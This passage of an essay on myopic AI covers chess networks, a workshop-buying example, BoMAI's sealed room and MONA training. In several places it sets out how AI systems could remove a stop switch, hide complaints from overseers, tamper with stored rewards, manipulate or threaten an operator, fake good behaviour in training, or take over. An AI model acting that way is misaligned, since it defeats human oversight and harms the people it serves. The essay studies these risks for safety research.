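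Engines that search are still much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, on a list for computer players that isn't directly comparable to Lichess ratings. But playing without search has become less unusual. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a network from the Leela project that also plays at grandmaster level without search, though it proposes a move directly and doesn't compare forecasts of the result.

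Pieces are the main resource in chess, but they don't count toward Y. Strong players who studied the games for Ruoss and colleagues found that the network often gives up pieces for a long-term advantage. In one game it gave up two pawns because its opponent's bishop could then not stop another pawn from reaching the far side of the board and becoming a queen. So a distant target doesn't always lead to hoarding resources.

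### The policy improvement theorem

A program that only ever compares single moves can still carry out a plan. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result about Markov decision processes, explains why.

Let π be an existing policy for playing the game. Let v(s) be the expected final result from position s if the player follows π to the end. Let q(s, a) be the expected final result if the player makes move a in position s and then follows π. A new policy, π′, makes the move with the highest q(s, a) in every position. By the policy improvement theorem, π′ does at least as well as π from every position. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the sufficient condition as q(s, π′(s)) ≥ v(s) for every s.

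The proof replaces the old moves with new ones, one at a time:

1. In the current position, the move that π would make is among the candidates, and its forecast is v(s). The best candidate has a forecast at least as high. So making one new move and then returning to π is at least as good as following π all along.
2. At the player's next turn, the same argument applies. Making a second new move before returning to π is at least as good as returning to it straight away.
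3. Each further replacement leaves the expected result as high or higher. By the end of the game no old moves are left, so the player has followed π′ throughout.

The argument treats the opponent as part of the surroundings, with habits that don't change.

For example, suppose a player can steer the game into position A or position B. Under the old policy, it wins 50% of the time from A and 60% from B, so it chooses B. There it compares moves again and finds one that the old policy always overlooked and that wins 80% of the time. The player therefore wins 80% of its games, although no forecast at the start was above 60% and it never looked two moves ahead.

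The result may not be the best possible. If the old policy also overlooks a move in A that wins 95% of the time, the loop still goes to B, because the forecast for A is based on the player continuing to overlook that move. A new predictor trained on the loop's own play in both positions would forecast 95% for A, and the loop would then go there. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the general procedure of repeating the improvement until the new policy is no better than the old one, at which point it is optimal.

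How far ahead the players effectively plan depends on the forecast target, even though they select one move at a time, because the forecast for each move covers the rest of the game. Similarly, a bakery's pricing system might set only today's price but score each option by the forecast number of regular customers in a year. Its daily choices would add up to a year-long strategy. Limiting a system to one small decision at a time therefore gives little protection against power-seeking if it makes each decision based on a distant result.

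The theorem assumes exact forecasts, and with inexact ones the loop can play worse than the policy its forecasts are based on. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that produced its training data was rated 2711. Under the usual Elo formula, the network would be expected to score about 9% of the points in a match between them. There was a similar gap for AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, which was rated 2470 with search and 1992 when it simply chose the move with the best forecast.

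Choosing the move with the highest forecast makes errors worse because it favours moves that the network overrates. In one game, the network ranked capturing a knight with its rook far above other moves and rated its position as better. Stockfish's evaluation differed, and by the next move the network's forecast had changed to match it.

### Trouble finishing won games

The network sometimes fails to win when it is far ahead. Stockfish gives no ordinary score when it finds a forced checkmate, so Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such moves as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves away the mate was. The network also sorts chances of winning into 128 bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and in a very strong position several moves can fall into the top bin. In a game against a person, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that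 forced mate in five.

Choosing a slower win does no harm by itself, but at the next move the network again has several nearly equal forecasts and no record of the plan it was following, so it may switch plans repeatedly. If each extra move carries a 1% risk of a serious mistake, 30 extra moves carry a 26% risk of at least one. Ruoss and colleagues report that the program sometimes drew such games and could even lose them.

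This is consistent with the theorem, even though every move has a forecast close to the maximum, because the last step of the proof needs the game to end or needs discounting to make the distant future negligible. If each new move only keeps the win available, the forecast can stay at 100% while the win never comes. Chess has rules against endless play, including a draw when the same position occurs three times, and an exact predictor would lower the forecast for any move that led to such a draw. The network can't do this reliably because its input is only the current position, without the moves that led to it.

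Ruoss and colleagues added two fixes. If a move would cause a draw by repetition, the program sets its chance of winning to 50%. If the top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Changing the target might also help. If a win lost 1% of its value for each move it took, mate in three would be worth about two percentage points more than mate in five, and that gap is wider than a bin.

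### Counting material a few moves ahead

Suppose an engine maximizes its material three moves from now, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. It can either win a pawn immediately or give up two pawns to promote another to a queen five moves later. Three moves ahead, the first option scores +1 and the second −2, so the engine takes the pawn. Five moves ahead, the second option scores +6, because the promotion gains 8 and the sacrifice loses 2.

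The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this problem the horizon effect in 1973. Human players learned to exploit it by building an advantage so slowly that the computer's search didn't detect it in time.

Making a new forecast at every move does not solve the problem, because the chance to make the sacrifice may have gone by the time the new queen would fall within the three-move window. The policy improvement theorem does not guarantee improvement here either, because its proof requires every forecast to be about the same final result, and this engine's forecasts are each about a different date. The engine also pursues pieces for their own sake, so it may win a queen and then lose the game to a checkmate just beyond its window. The network puts winning the game ahead of winning pieces, although both programs choose one move at a time from the same list of legal moves.

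### Language-model agents that simulate outcomes

Researchers now build similar loops around language models. *R-WoM* (2025) describes an agent that operates a computer. At each step, a language model proposes several actions. A world model, which predicts what the computer would show next, then simulates k steps ahead for each action. A separate function scores each simulated course so that the agent can favour the best one. The simulation is meant to avoid trial and error, since many actions on a computer are hard or impossible to undo.

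The simulation horizon is k steps, but the target horizon depends on the score. If the score measures what the agent has achieved by step k, the agent resembles the engine that counts material. If the score estimates how likely the whole task is to succeed from there, the target covers the whole task, and the agent resembles the chess network even when k is 1. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes shallow lookahead as needing little computation but being myopic. That is correct for the first kind of score, but for the second it could mislead readers about how far ahead the agent's actions are aimed.

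*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a far-reaching criterion without any simulation. Its agents carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, one language model proposes four or eight actions, and another picks the one most likely to make real progress towards completing the task. This raised the success rate by 5–10%, and the agents took fewer turns and were less likely to get stuck repeating failed commands. Part of the gain may come from having a better model make the decisions, since the models that picked the actions solved about 82% and 88% of the tasks on their own, compared with 47% and 73% for the models that proposed them.

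Bhandari and colleagues also prove a version of the policy improvement theorem with a weaker condition. The new policy's choices need to be at least as good as the old policy's only on average, over the situations the new policy leads to, rather than in every situation. Each choice is judged by how things would go if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. An agent can therefore choose badly in some situations and still improve overall, as long as its better choices make up for it.

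A bad forecast can do more damage on a real computer than on a chessboard. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), which presents an agent that simulates several actions before choosing one, warns that inaccurate predictions could lead to unsafe actions and that such an agent would need human oversight. Accurate predictions can also be a problem if the target is distant. The chess network can only choose among legal moves, so a distant target never leads it to act outside the game, but a language model can propose almost any command the computer accepts, including ones that copy files, acquire more computing time or change who has access.

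## A workshop that buys machines: repeated selection with a bounded window

The Doom player forecasts less than four seconds ahead, and nothing it collects lasts longer than a minute. In many other settings, resources last and can be used to obtain more. A system that repeatedly maximizes a forecast can then accumulate resources without limit, even though each forecast covers only a few steps. The following workshop is an invented example.

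The workshop starts with three machines, each making 1 unit of goods per step. A new machine costs 3 units, starts work in the next step and never wears out, and the workshop can buy fractions of a machine. At every step, a selection loop either keeps that step's output or spends it all on new machines. Y is the output kept during this step and the next k steps, so the loop has a rolling window.

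Suppose the predictor assumes that the workshop will keep all its output after the current step. A new machine then costs 3 units now and adds 1 unit in each of the next k steps, so buying it changes the forecast by k − 3.

| k | Forecast if it keeps this step's output | Forecast if it buys a machine | Gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | +2 |

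A larger stock of machines multiplies both forecasts by the same factor, so the same choice wins at every step. A loop with k = 2 therefore never buys, and one with k = 5 always does. In each step, a machine earns a third of the price of a new one, so reinvesting everything multiplies the stock by 4/3. With k = 5, the workshop has about 53 machines after ten steps and 5.3 million after fifty, although each forecast covers only five steps.

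The window limits the payback time of each purchase (how long it takes to earn back its cost), but not the total the loop acquires. A window that prevents buying at one price may also fail to prevent it at a lower price. If the price fell to 1.5 units, the loop with k = 2 would start buying too, and its stock would grow by two thirds per step, compared with one third in the original example.

Growth can also lead a loop to start preventing interference. In the stop-switch example, the system earned 10 per step, and its rolling ten-step window was slightly too short to justify paying 5 to remove the switch. The expected loss from keeping the switch is proportional to earnings, while the cost of removal stays at 5, so removal raises the ten-step forecast once earnings exceed about 11.4 per step. If that system could buy machines, 15% growth in earnings would be enough to make it remove the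 switch, with the same window and predictor.

### Forecasts that assume the buying will stop

The loop with k = 5 buys in the first step because it forecasts that the workshop will then keep 20 units by the end of step 6. In step 2, with four machines, it forecasts 26.7 units for buying and 24 for keeping, so it buys again. By the end of step 6 it has bought six times and kept nothing, whereas it would have kept 18 units if it had never bought a machine. People can behave similarly when they plan every year to start enjoying their savings the next year.

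A better predictor would learn this pattern. Suppose it predicts that the loop will buy at every later step. Buying now then leads to nothing kept within the window, while keeping now leads to 3 units, so the loop keeps its output. But if the predictor learns from this and predicts that the loop will go on keeping, buying now scores 20 and keeping scores 18, so the loop buys. Predicting either "always buy" or "always keep" therefore leads the loop to do the opposite. An owner who periodically retrains the predictor on recent records might see the workshop alternate between stretches of buying and stretches of keeping.

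Some changing schedules do fit their own forecasts. One of them is to buy for five steps, keep for four, and repeat:

- A machine bought in the first of the five buying steps grows into 3.16 machines through reinvestment. These make 3.16 units in the first keeping step, which is the last step in the window. That is slightly more than the cost of 3, so the loop buys.
- A machine bought in the first keeping step would make 3 units before buying resumed, which only equals its cost. In the remaining keeping steps it would make even less, so the loop keeps its output.

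The forecasts are correct under this schedule. Correctly predicting the loop's later choices slows the accumulation, but the stock still more than quadruples every nine steps.

With k = 2, by contrast, buying is not worthwhile under any assumption about later choices, because a machine can add at most 2 units within the window. In this example, a window shorter than the payback time prevents buying however well the predictor foresees the loop's own behaviour.

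### A fixed deadline

Suppose instead that Y is the total output kept by the end of step 10. A machine bought in step 1 has nine productive steps ahead of it, and one bought in step 6 has four, so buying raises the forecast in each of the first six steps. A machine bought in step 7 would only earn back its cost in the three steps left, and one bought later would reduce the total. The workshop therefore stops buying after step 6, when it has about 16.9 machines, and keeps 67.4 units by the deadline. It would have kept 30 if it had never bought any.

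This result is also better than the loop forecast. In step 1, the forecast for buying would be 36 units if the workshop were expected to keep its output from then on. The later changes of plan only added to the total, as the policy improvement theorem implies. With a rolling window, the workshop instead spends output in later steps that earlier forecasts had counted as kept.

A fixed deadline makes acquisition stop, but the workshop can acquire a great deal first. With a deadline at step 100, it would keep buying until step 96 and end up with about three trillion machines. Renewing the deadline removes much of the protection. If the owner sets a new ten-step deadline whenever the old one passes, the machines carry over and the stock grows 5.6-fold every ten steps. That is slower than the 17.8-fold growth of the rolling window with k = 5, but it also continues indefinitely. A company that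 sets a new profit target every January is in a similar position.

### A button that costs the next episode

In the workshop, a lasting asset links one step to the next, but steps can also become linked because the decision-makers in them are alike. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that, when pressed, gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode (a stretch of activity that training scores separately) and −10 in the next.

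In the paper, the desired behavior is to press reliably. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, and so does a deceptive system that behaves well in training to act differently afterwards.

An agent that cares only about the current episode might not press, although it seems certain to. If every agent in the sequence presses, each one after the first ends up with −9, and if none does, each ends up with 0. Every agent except the first, which has no predecessor to harm it, would therefore benefit from an agreement not to press. The agents can't negotiate, but they may not need to, because an agent that knows its predecessor reasoned the same way can treat its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's. Cooperation on these grounds is called superrationality.

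Even weak evidence can make refraining the better choice. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if this agent presses, and q the same probability if this agent refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10p on average and refraining is worth −10q, so refraining is better whenever p exceeds q by more than ten percentage points. For example, with p at 60% and q at 45%, pressing is worth −5 and refraining is worth −4.5.

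But the agent can't change what its predecessor has already done. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, therefore presses. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers building agents that turn down all such deals. It warns that causal agents may not stay causal, because agents that accept the deals do better on many problems, which gives a causal agent a reason to modify itself.

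A comment on the paper argues that common training methods favour pressing anyway, because they reinforce individual actions and pressing adds 1 to the current episode's reward whatever the predecessor did. An outer training loop, which selects among whole learners, could favour refraining.

In a selection loop, the result depends on whether the predictor treats an action as imposed or as observed. If it treats the action as evidence about the previous step, it assigns a lower probability to that step having pressed when it forecasts refraining than when it forecasts pressing. The loop may then refrain, although no part of it reasons about other agents. If the predictor treats the action as imposed, the forecast for pressing is higher by exactly 1. The same is true if the records show whether the previous step pressed, because the present choice then adds no evidence about it.

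Uncertainty about its place in the sequence can also lead an agent to refrain. In another version of the example, an agent that presses after step 1,000 also loses 10. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses, but one that doesn't know its step number has some chance r of being past step 1,000. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10r on average, so the agent refrains if r is above 10%. This doesn't depend on treating actions as evidence about other agents. A predictor without access to the step number would produce the same average, and a reliable clock would remove the uncertainty.

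The paper gives a related example with two short-sighted players who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets −1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before the rewards are assigned, each player's expected reward when only one defects is 0.5. The players are still as selfish and short-sighted as before, but each now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, since cooperating gives an expected 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector.

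### Other ways to link the steps

Ordinary trade can also give a short-horizon system long-range effects. A loop that maximizes today's takings will sign a contract to build something next month if the customer pays today. When next month comes, the loop has no built-in reason to honour the contract, so the customer needs some way to enforce it, such as a penalty that falls on the day the loop breaks it. Only the customer has a long-range aim here. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the danger in systems that want reward, deployment or something similar. Many of them would be satisfied with little, so people or other AI systems trying to take power could easily win them over.

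A one-step target can also include someone's estimate of later consequences. For example, a manager might score today's software change by how many customers she expects it to bring in next year. Both these estimates and trade could affect any ordinary selection loop, even without an agent inside the predictor, because the forecast for an action already includes the manager's score or the payment.

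Some other routes do require an agent in or behind the predictions. For example, a predictor may model a person who plans years ahead. If a designer has the system take each action the predictor predicts that person would take next, the system carries out the person's plans, even if each prediction covers only a short period.

Training might also produce a network with its own goals instead of a plain predictor. It might favour an open-ended goal, such as keeping as much output as possible, over one that expires at midnight, because the open-ended goal may be simpler for a network to represent. This is speculative, since nobody has a good general account of which goals are simple for a network.

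Training might also lengthen a network's horizon because a longer horizon raises its score. Suppose a network's only goal is to make red parts, while training rewards parts of any colour. If its horizon is short, it makes too many red parts and scores badly. If its goal also covers future parts, it has a reason to make parts of every colour for now, so that training doesn't change the goal. Training could therefore improve the score either by correcting the goal or by extending the horizon. This couldn't happen to a predictor that only forecasts, because it would have no such goal to protect.

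Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds two more speculative routes. A system that cares only about its current reward might expect a future AI to take control and reward it retroactively for having helped. Or it might believe it is already in a simulation that a future AI is running to encourage that kind of help.

Redwood Research describes these as possibilities for AI systems with motives. But the simulation route could also affect a selection loop with no motives if its predictor assigned the idea a high enough probability. If helping reduces ordinary output by 1 unit and the imagined simulator would add 1,000 units to Y, a probability just over 0.1% makes helping the action with the highest forecast.

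### Do many short horizons add up to a long one?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems with short-term goals could provide most of the benefits of powerful AI without the danger of a system pursuing its own long-range plans. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing stocks for next week as short-term goals, and maximizing a company's value over ten years as a long-term one.

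In their view, humans would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were far more useful than other AI systems in several key areas. They doubt that these systems would have such an advantage, because better reasoning helps less as the horizon grows. Even the best weather models, for example, are hardly better than simple averages for a date far enough ahead. Long-range success is also hard to learn from because it is rare. If every step carries a 10% risk of a dead end, about 35% of attempts survive ten steps, but only 0.003% survive a hundred.

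Barak and Edelman apply this to an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. They consider it unfounded to worry that the system would write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then collect high scores on later tasks, because training rewards it for each task separately. They give a similar example with GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word of human text. GPT-3 didn't start endlessly repeating "blah", although a system maximizing its total accuracy over its own output might do so, accepting a few bad predictions at first because the repetition would soon be very predictable.

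These examples support the claim about targets that cover a single task, since the system would have to accept a loss now for a benefit outside its target. If the target covers several tasks, the later benefit can fall inside it and outweigh the loss. For example, if writing a faulty test loses 1 on the current task and gains 0.5 on each later one, a system whose target also includes the next three tasks would gain 0.5 overall by writing it.

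Training has also moved towards longer targets. Redwood Research says it is standard practice to give language models a single reward at the end of an episode, which it defines as any set of actions that share a reward, even across several transcripts. It considers a takeover unlikely to increase the reward if the reward comes after one small job, but much more plausibly able to if the system treats its whole deployment as one episode.

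The argument that the distant future is hard to predict is also less reassuring about accumulating resources than about elaborate plans. Every purchase in the workshop pays for itself within five steps. The loop would make the same purchases if everything from the sixth step onward were completely unpredictable, and it would still own millions of machines after fifty steps. However, it isn't using them for any distant aim. With k = 5 and a predictor that expects it to start keeping units, it never keeps any. It also wouldn't behave well for years in order to seize control later if behaving well lowered the forecast in every window along the way.

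One reader objects in a comment on the essay that an AI system would need only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none works.

Other commenters worried that owners could lengthen the horizon while trying to fix problems. Suppose an AI programmer is scored on the first hour after its software is released, and it learns to hide user complaints during that hour. The owner finds out a week later, labels these cases as failures and retrains the system. The system may learn to stop hiding complaints, or it may learn to hide them only in ways that a check a week later would miss. In the second case, its effective horizon has grown from an hour to more than a week, and another round of corrections could extend it further. One reply was that businesses paying for the system would notice some of the tampering and be alarmed. That seems likely at first,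 but it is less reassuring if every discovery leads to the same kind of retraining.

Carlsmith argues, in a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, that short-horizon systems can serve a long-range goal without having one. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes one step at a time, aiming only to maximize the reward for that step. If the person can recognize good steps but not come up with them, and the system can't seize control of the reward, its best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such a system as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon.

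The long-range direction comes from the person's judgement, so the result depends on how good that judgement is. If the system can persuade the person to reward bad plans, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans optimized for a takeover. He still lists four reasons for doubt. Some important tasks may be too hard for people to check even one step at a time. Developers may not be able to control which goals their systems develop. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-range one. Finally, training a system directly on the long-range goal may work better, which would pressure companies to do that instead.

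Carlsmith's succession of agents could in principle work together against the person they serve. Redwood Research examines this possibility for systems in which each action is chosen only to maximize its own reward. Earlier actions would have to take risks for the benefit of later ones, and the actions that finally gained control of the reward would gain nothing by rewarding the earlier ones. Each action would also have an incentive to leave the risky work to the others. Redwood Research doesn't find these obstacles very reassuring, because a system that controlled the reward could reward the earlier actions with almost no sacrifice, so giving them even slight weight could be enough. A selection loop gives other steps no such weight unless Y includes their results, or unless its predictor treats the current choice as evidence of what the other steps choose.

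## Boxed Myopic AI: a time limit and a sealed room

Scoring a system on only a few minutes of reward won't stop it from seizing control of that reward if it can do so within those minutes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) therefore combines a time limit with a physical barrier. Its design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), maximizes its reward over one episode. It spends the episode in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode.

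### How the design works

At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave the sealed room early, but the computer gives every remaining step a reward of 0 before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. The computer has no connection to the outside world.

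BoMAI is a selection loop that chooses whole plans. It considers many world models, programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards for any sequence of actions. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model given the history so far and follows the plan with the highest forecast. The forecast target Y is the total reward for that episode, which has a fixed deadline.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the design that he opened in 2019, Cohen explains that the mentor is needed because an agent that explored by itself would eventually have to try killing everyone to check whether this produced a high reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of needing the mentor falls towards zero and that BoMAI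 eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

### Why a time limit is not enough

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 60 in total. An agent with internet access might spend 20 steps gaining control of the computer that records its reward, earning nothing during that time, and then collect 1 per step for the other 80. Taking over earns more than honest work if it takes fewer than 40 steps. In a 30-step episode, the takeover has to take fewer than 12. A shorter episode therefore helps only if the agent can't take over that quickly.

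In the sealed room, the agent would need the operator to leave and tamper with the reward on its behalf. If the operator leaves after step 20, the remaining 80 steps score 0, so the plan scores at most 20 and honest work is better.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the same problem for two other targets. The first is success in a debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which one earns the reward. Without a sealed room, either system could benefit from gaining enough outside power to settle the debate in its own favour. The second target is how accurately the operator predicts events after talking to the system. Outside a sealed room, the system could raise its score by gaining power and replacing the operator with a better predictor.

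The room cuts a causal path. Without it, the path runs like this:

action → operator or network → outside world → this episode's reward

While the door is shut, an action can affect the reward only through what happens in the room. Once the door opens, the operator can carry effects into the outside world, and the next operator can bring them back into the room, but they can then change only the rewards of later episodes, which BoMAI's objective excludes. Cohen and colleagues show these links in a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what.

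The time limit and the room need each other. If BoMAI also counted later episodes, it would have a reason to send the operator out with instructions. If the room leaked, outside events could change the current reward. (BoMAI counts only what its actions cause, so it also has no reason to cooperate with other episodes in the way the agents with the button might.)

BoMAI still has instrumental incentives inside the room. In the online discussion, a commenter imagines an operator who describes some symptoms and asks BoMAI whether to seek emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, saying so would make the operator leave and reduce the remaining rewards to 0, so BoMAI would answer no. Letting the operator end the episode by entering a single reward would remove this incentive.

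### Two world models that fit the same data

So far, the argument has been about what really determines the reward. But BoMAI chooses actions using a world model that it has to learn, and that model could be wrong in a dangerous way. Consider two possibilities:

- The reward is the number that the operator types.
- The reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, even if something changes that number after the episode.

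If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every reward correctly, so BoMAI can't distinguish them from ordinary experience. Their predictions differ only for actions that BoMAI has never taken. But the best plan depends on which model BoMAI uses. Under the second model, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

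Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second model by penalizing memory use. Each world model is a program that alternates between two phases. During an episode, the model reads actions and outputs replies and rewards, using at most ℓ cells of memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. Each of these ℓ cells multiplies the model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1.

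The first model can hold the outside world fixed during an episode and compute what happened there afterwards. The second has to compute an action's outside consequences before it can output a reward, so it should need more memory during the episode. If it needs 20 extra cells and β is 0.5, it starts out about a million times less probable, other things being equal. That ratio never changes, because both models fit the data equally well.

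The 2021 version also counts a program's internal states as memory, treating each doubling of the number of states as one more cell. This makes it harder for a program to avoid the penalty by storing information in its states.

### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. An agent is unambitious if it plans with a benign model. The theorem is:

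As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

"Unambitious" therefore means only that BoMAI has no reason to change the outside world. It may still be dishonest or manipulate the operator.

The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- The true world model and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers.
- Any world model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
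- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI.

The proof combines two results. First, BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts accurately for the actions BoMAI takes. Second, a heavy memory penalty probably stops BoMAI from choosing models that need more memory than the true one. Some risk remains because chance events can favour a false model. If all the models that need more memory start with a combined probability 1,000 times smaller than the true model's, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to them forever is below 1 in 1,000. The memory assumption then implies that any remaining accurate model is benign.

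A heavier penalty makes the theorem's conclusion more likely but slows learning. The penalty also applies to the true model, which needs a lot of memory, so BoMAI needs more data before it prefers that model to a crude one.

The memory assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from ten simple control problems. For each, they took the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. The widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers and 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But for an easier version of the robot task, also described by 24 numbers, the widest layer had only 400. The assumption is about adding an outside world to a model of the same room, and they found no data on that. It also has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, including models whose rewards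 correspond to nothing recognizable.

### Ideas that leave with the operator

The theorem doesn't cover side effects that BoMAI has no reason to cause. In the online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worried that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a world view that makes him generous with rewards, and that the operator might spread it after going home. If that world view were harmful and very persuasive, it could do lasting damage, even though BoMAI gains nothing from what happens after the door opens.

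Cohen replied that BoMAI has no incentive to give the operator the skills to take over the world, and that an outcome as surprising as human extinction is unlikely unless something is optimizing for it. He compared the worry to the question of whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which people were right to check. He also suggested putting a second person in the room to watch for signs of manipulation and end the episode if they saw any. If manipulation still occurred, the designers could change the set-up and try again.

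The objection is that repeated attempts might block the harmless kinds of manipulation one by one until the system found a catastrophic kind. Cohen disagreed, and the discussion didn't settle the point. His argument about optimization is reasonable for extinction but weaker for the spread of an idea, because an idea that strongly affects the operator may well affect other people too.

BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This defence works if he still controls his own judgement.

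### Leaks from the room

One commenter didn't trust a door with a kill switch to contain a superintelligent system. Cohen agreed that the design is safe only if the room is secure. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each layer. The operator types by blocking laser beams, so he can't touch the computer. If air leaks into a vacuum, sensors erase the computer's memory and blow up the installation. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's job would be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

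They also consider vibrations through the supports, radio waves and subatomic particles. Their argument that no signal gets out relies on physical assumptions, including that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes, and they leave part of the engineering unsolved.

A leak gives BoMAI an incentive to seek outside power only if using that power can affect its reward before the episode ends. If an accomplice would need a day to act on a message, sending it can't raise BoMAI's reward in a ten-minute episode. Shorter episodes can therefore reduce the risk from an imperfect room, but only if nobody outside can act before the episode ends.

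The same commenter suggested that being able to manipulate the operator reduces BoMAI's incentive to escape, because it wouldn't need a difficult escape if it could get full reward by persuasion. Making the operator harder to manipulate could then increase the incentive to exploit leaks. Cohen disagreed that this explains the design's safety, and said the design is safe because BoMAI has no use for outside power. He is right if the room is perfectly sealed, but the commenter's trade-off seems real if it isn't.

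### The cost in usefulness

BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Paul Christiano argued in the discussion that anyone who relied on it in a complicated world would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen proposed using the boxed AI repeatedly. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside the room, and come back better able to judge the next one. In another episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. A commenter objected that this argument would also be designed to convince, so it would need a counter-argument, and the number of possible exchanges would grow exponentially. Cohen accepted this but expected operators to get better at recognizing bad reasoning. The debate and prediction targets in the 2021 paper are tied more directly to correct answers,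 but they still require the sealed room.

Another commenter expected owners to remove the restrictions so they could use the system continuously. Cohen doubted they would if they believed doing so could wipe out humanity. Competition between companies or countries could still pressure them to take the risk.

### Before the limit

The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious, and a catastrophe before then could be irreversible. Christiano pointed out that eventual safety is easier to prove than it looks if nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. A bad model loses probability each time it leads to an unusual action and predicts the result wrongly, so it can cause trouble only a limited number of times. Cohen replied that his proof aims to rule out bad models without ever testing the dangerous actions they recommend.

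Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that BoMAI would be unambitious early on. Episodes led by the mentor can quickly teach it that rewards stop when the door opens, probably before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. But these episodes also fit the model in which the reward is a stored number, since nobody tampered with the memory during them.

Nobody can run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The BoMAI paper presents the design as a theoretical guide for practical systems, which would need their own safety analysis.

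### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, including agents that don't use reinforcement learning (training by reward). They expect tests to miss this tendency in sufficiently capable agents. Giving an agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, but a test without that chance may reveal little about what the agent would do if it had one.

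They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that an AI agent carries out autonomously.

A rule based only on how far ahead an agent plans could miss the problem that the sealed room addresses. In the earlier example, the agent with internet access plans only 100 steps ahead, which might take a minute, but it still gains by taking over if it can do so in fewer than 40 steps.

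## Training on one step at a time with far-sighted approval

A sealed room is expensive, and a system inside it can't work on anything that outlasts the episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to do without the room by shortening the horizon to a single step. Their training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. A system can therefore learn to carry out long tasks, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

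MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step when at least two actions earn the reward only in combination. For example, an agent might switch off a smoke alarm and then burn rubbish indoors. MONA does not address reward hacking that takes a single action, such as a chatbot flattering its user.

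### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what the action at step i should maximize:

| Training method | Quantity to maximize at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ], up to the last step |
| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

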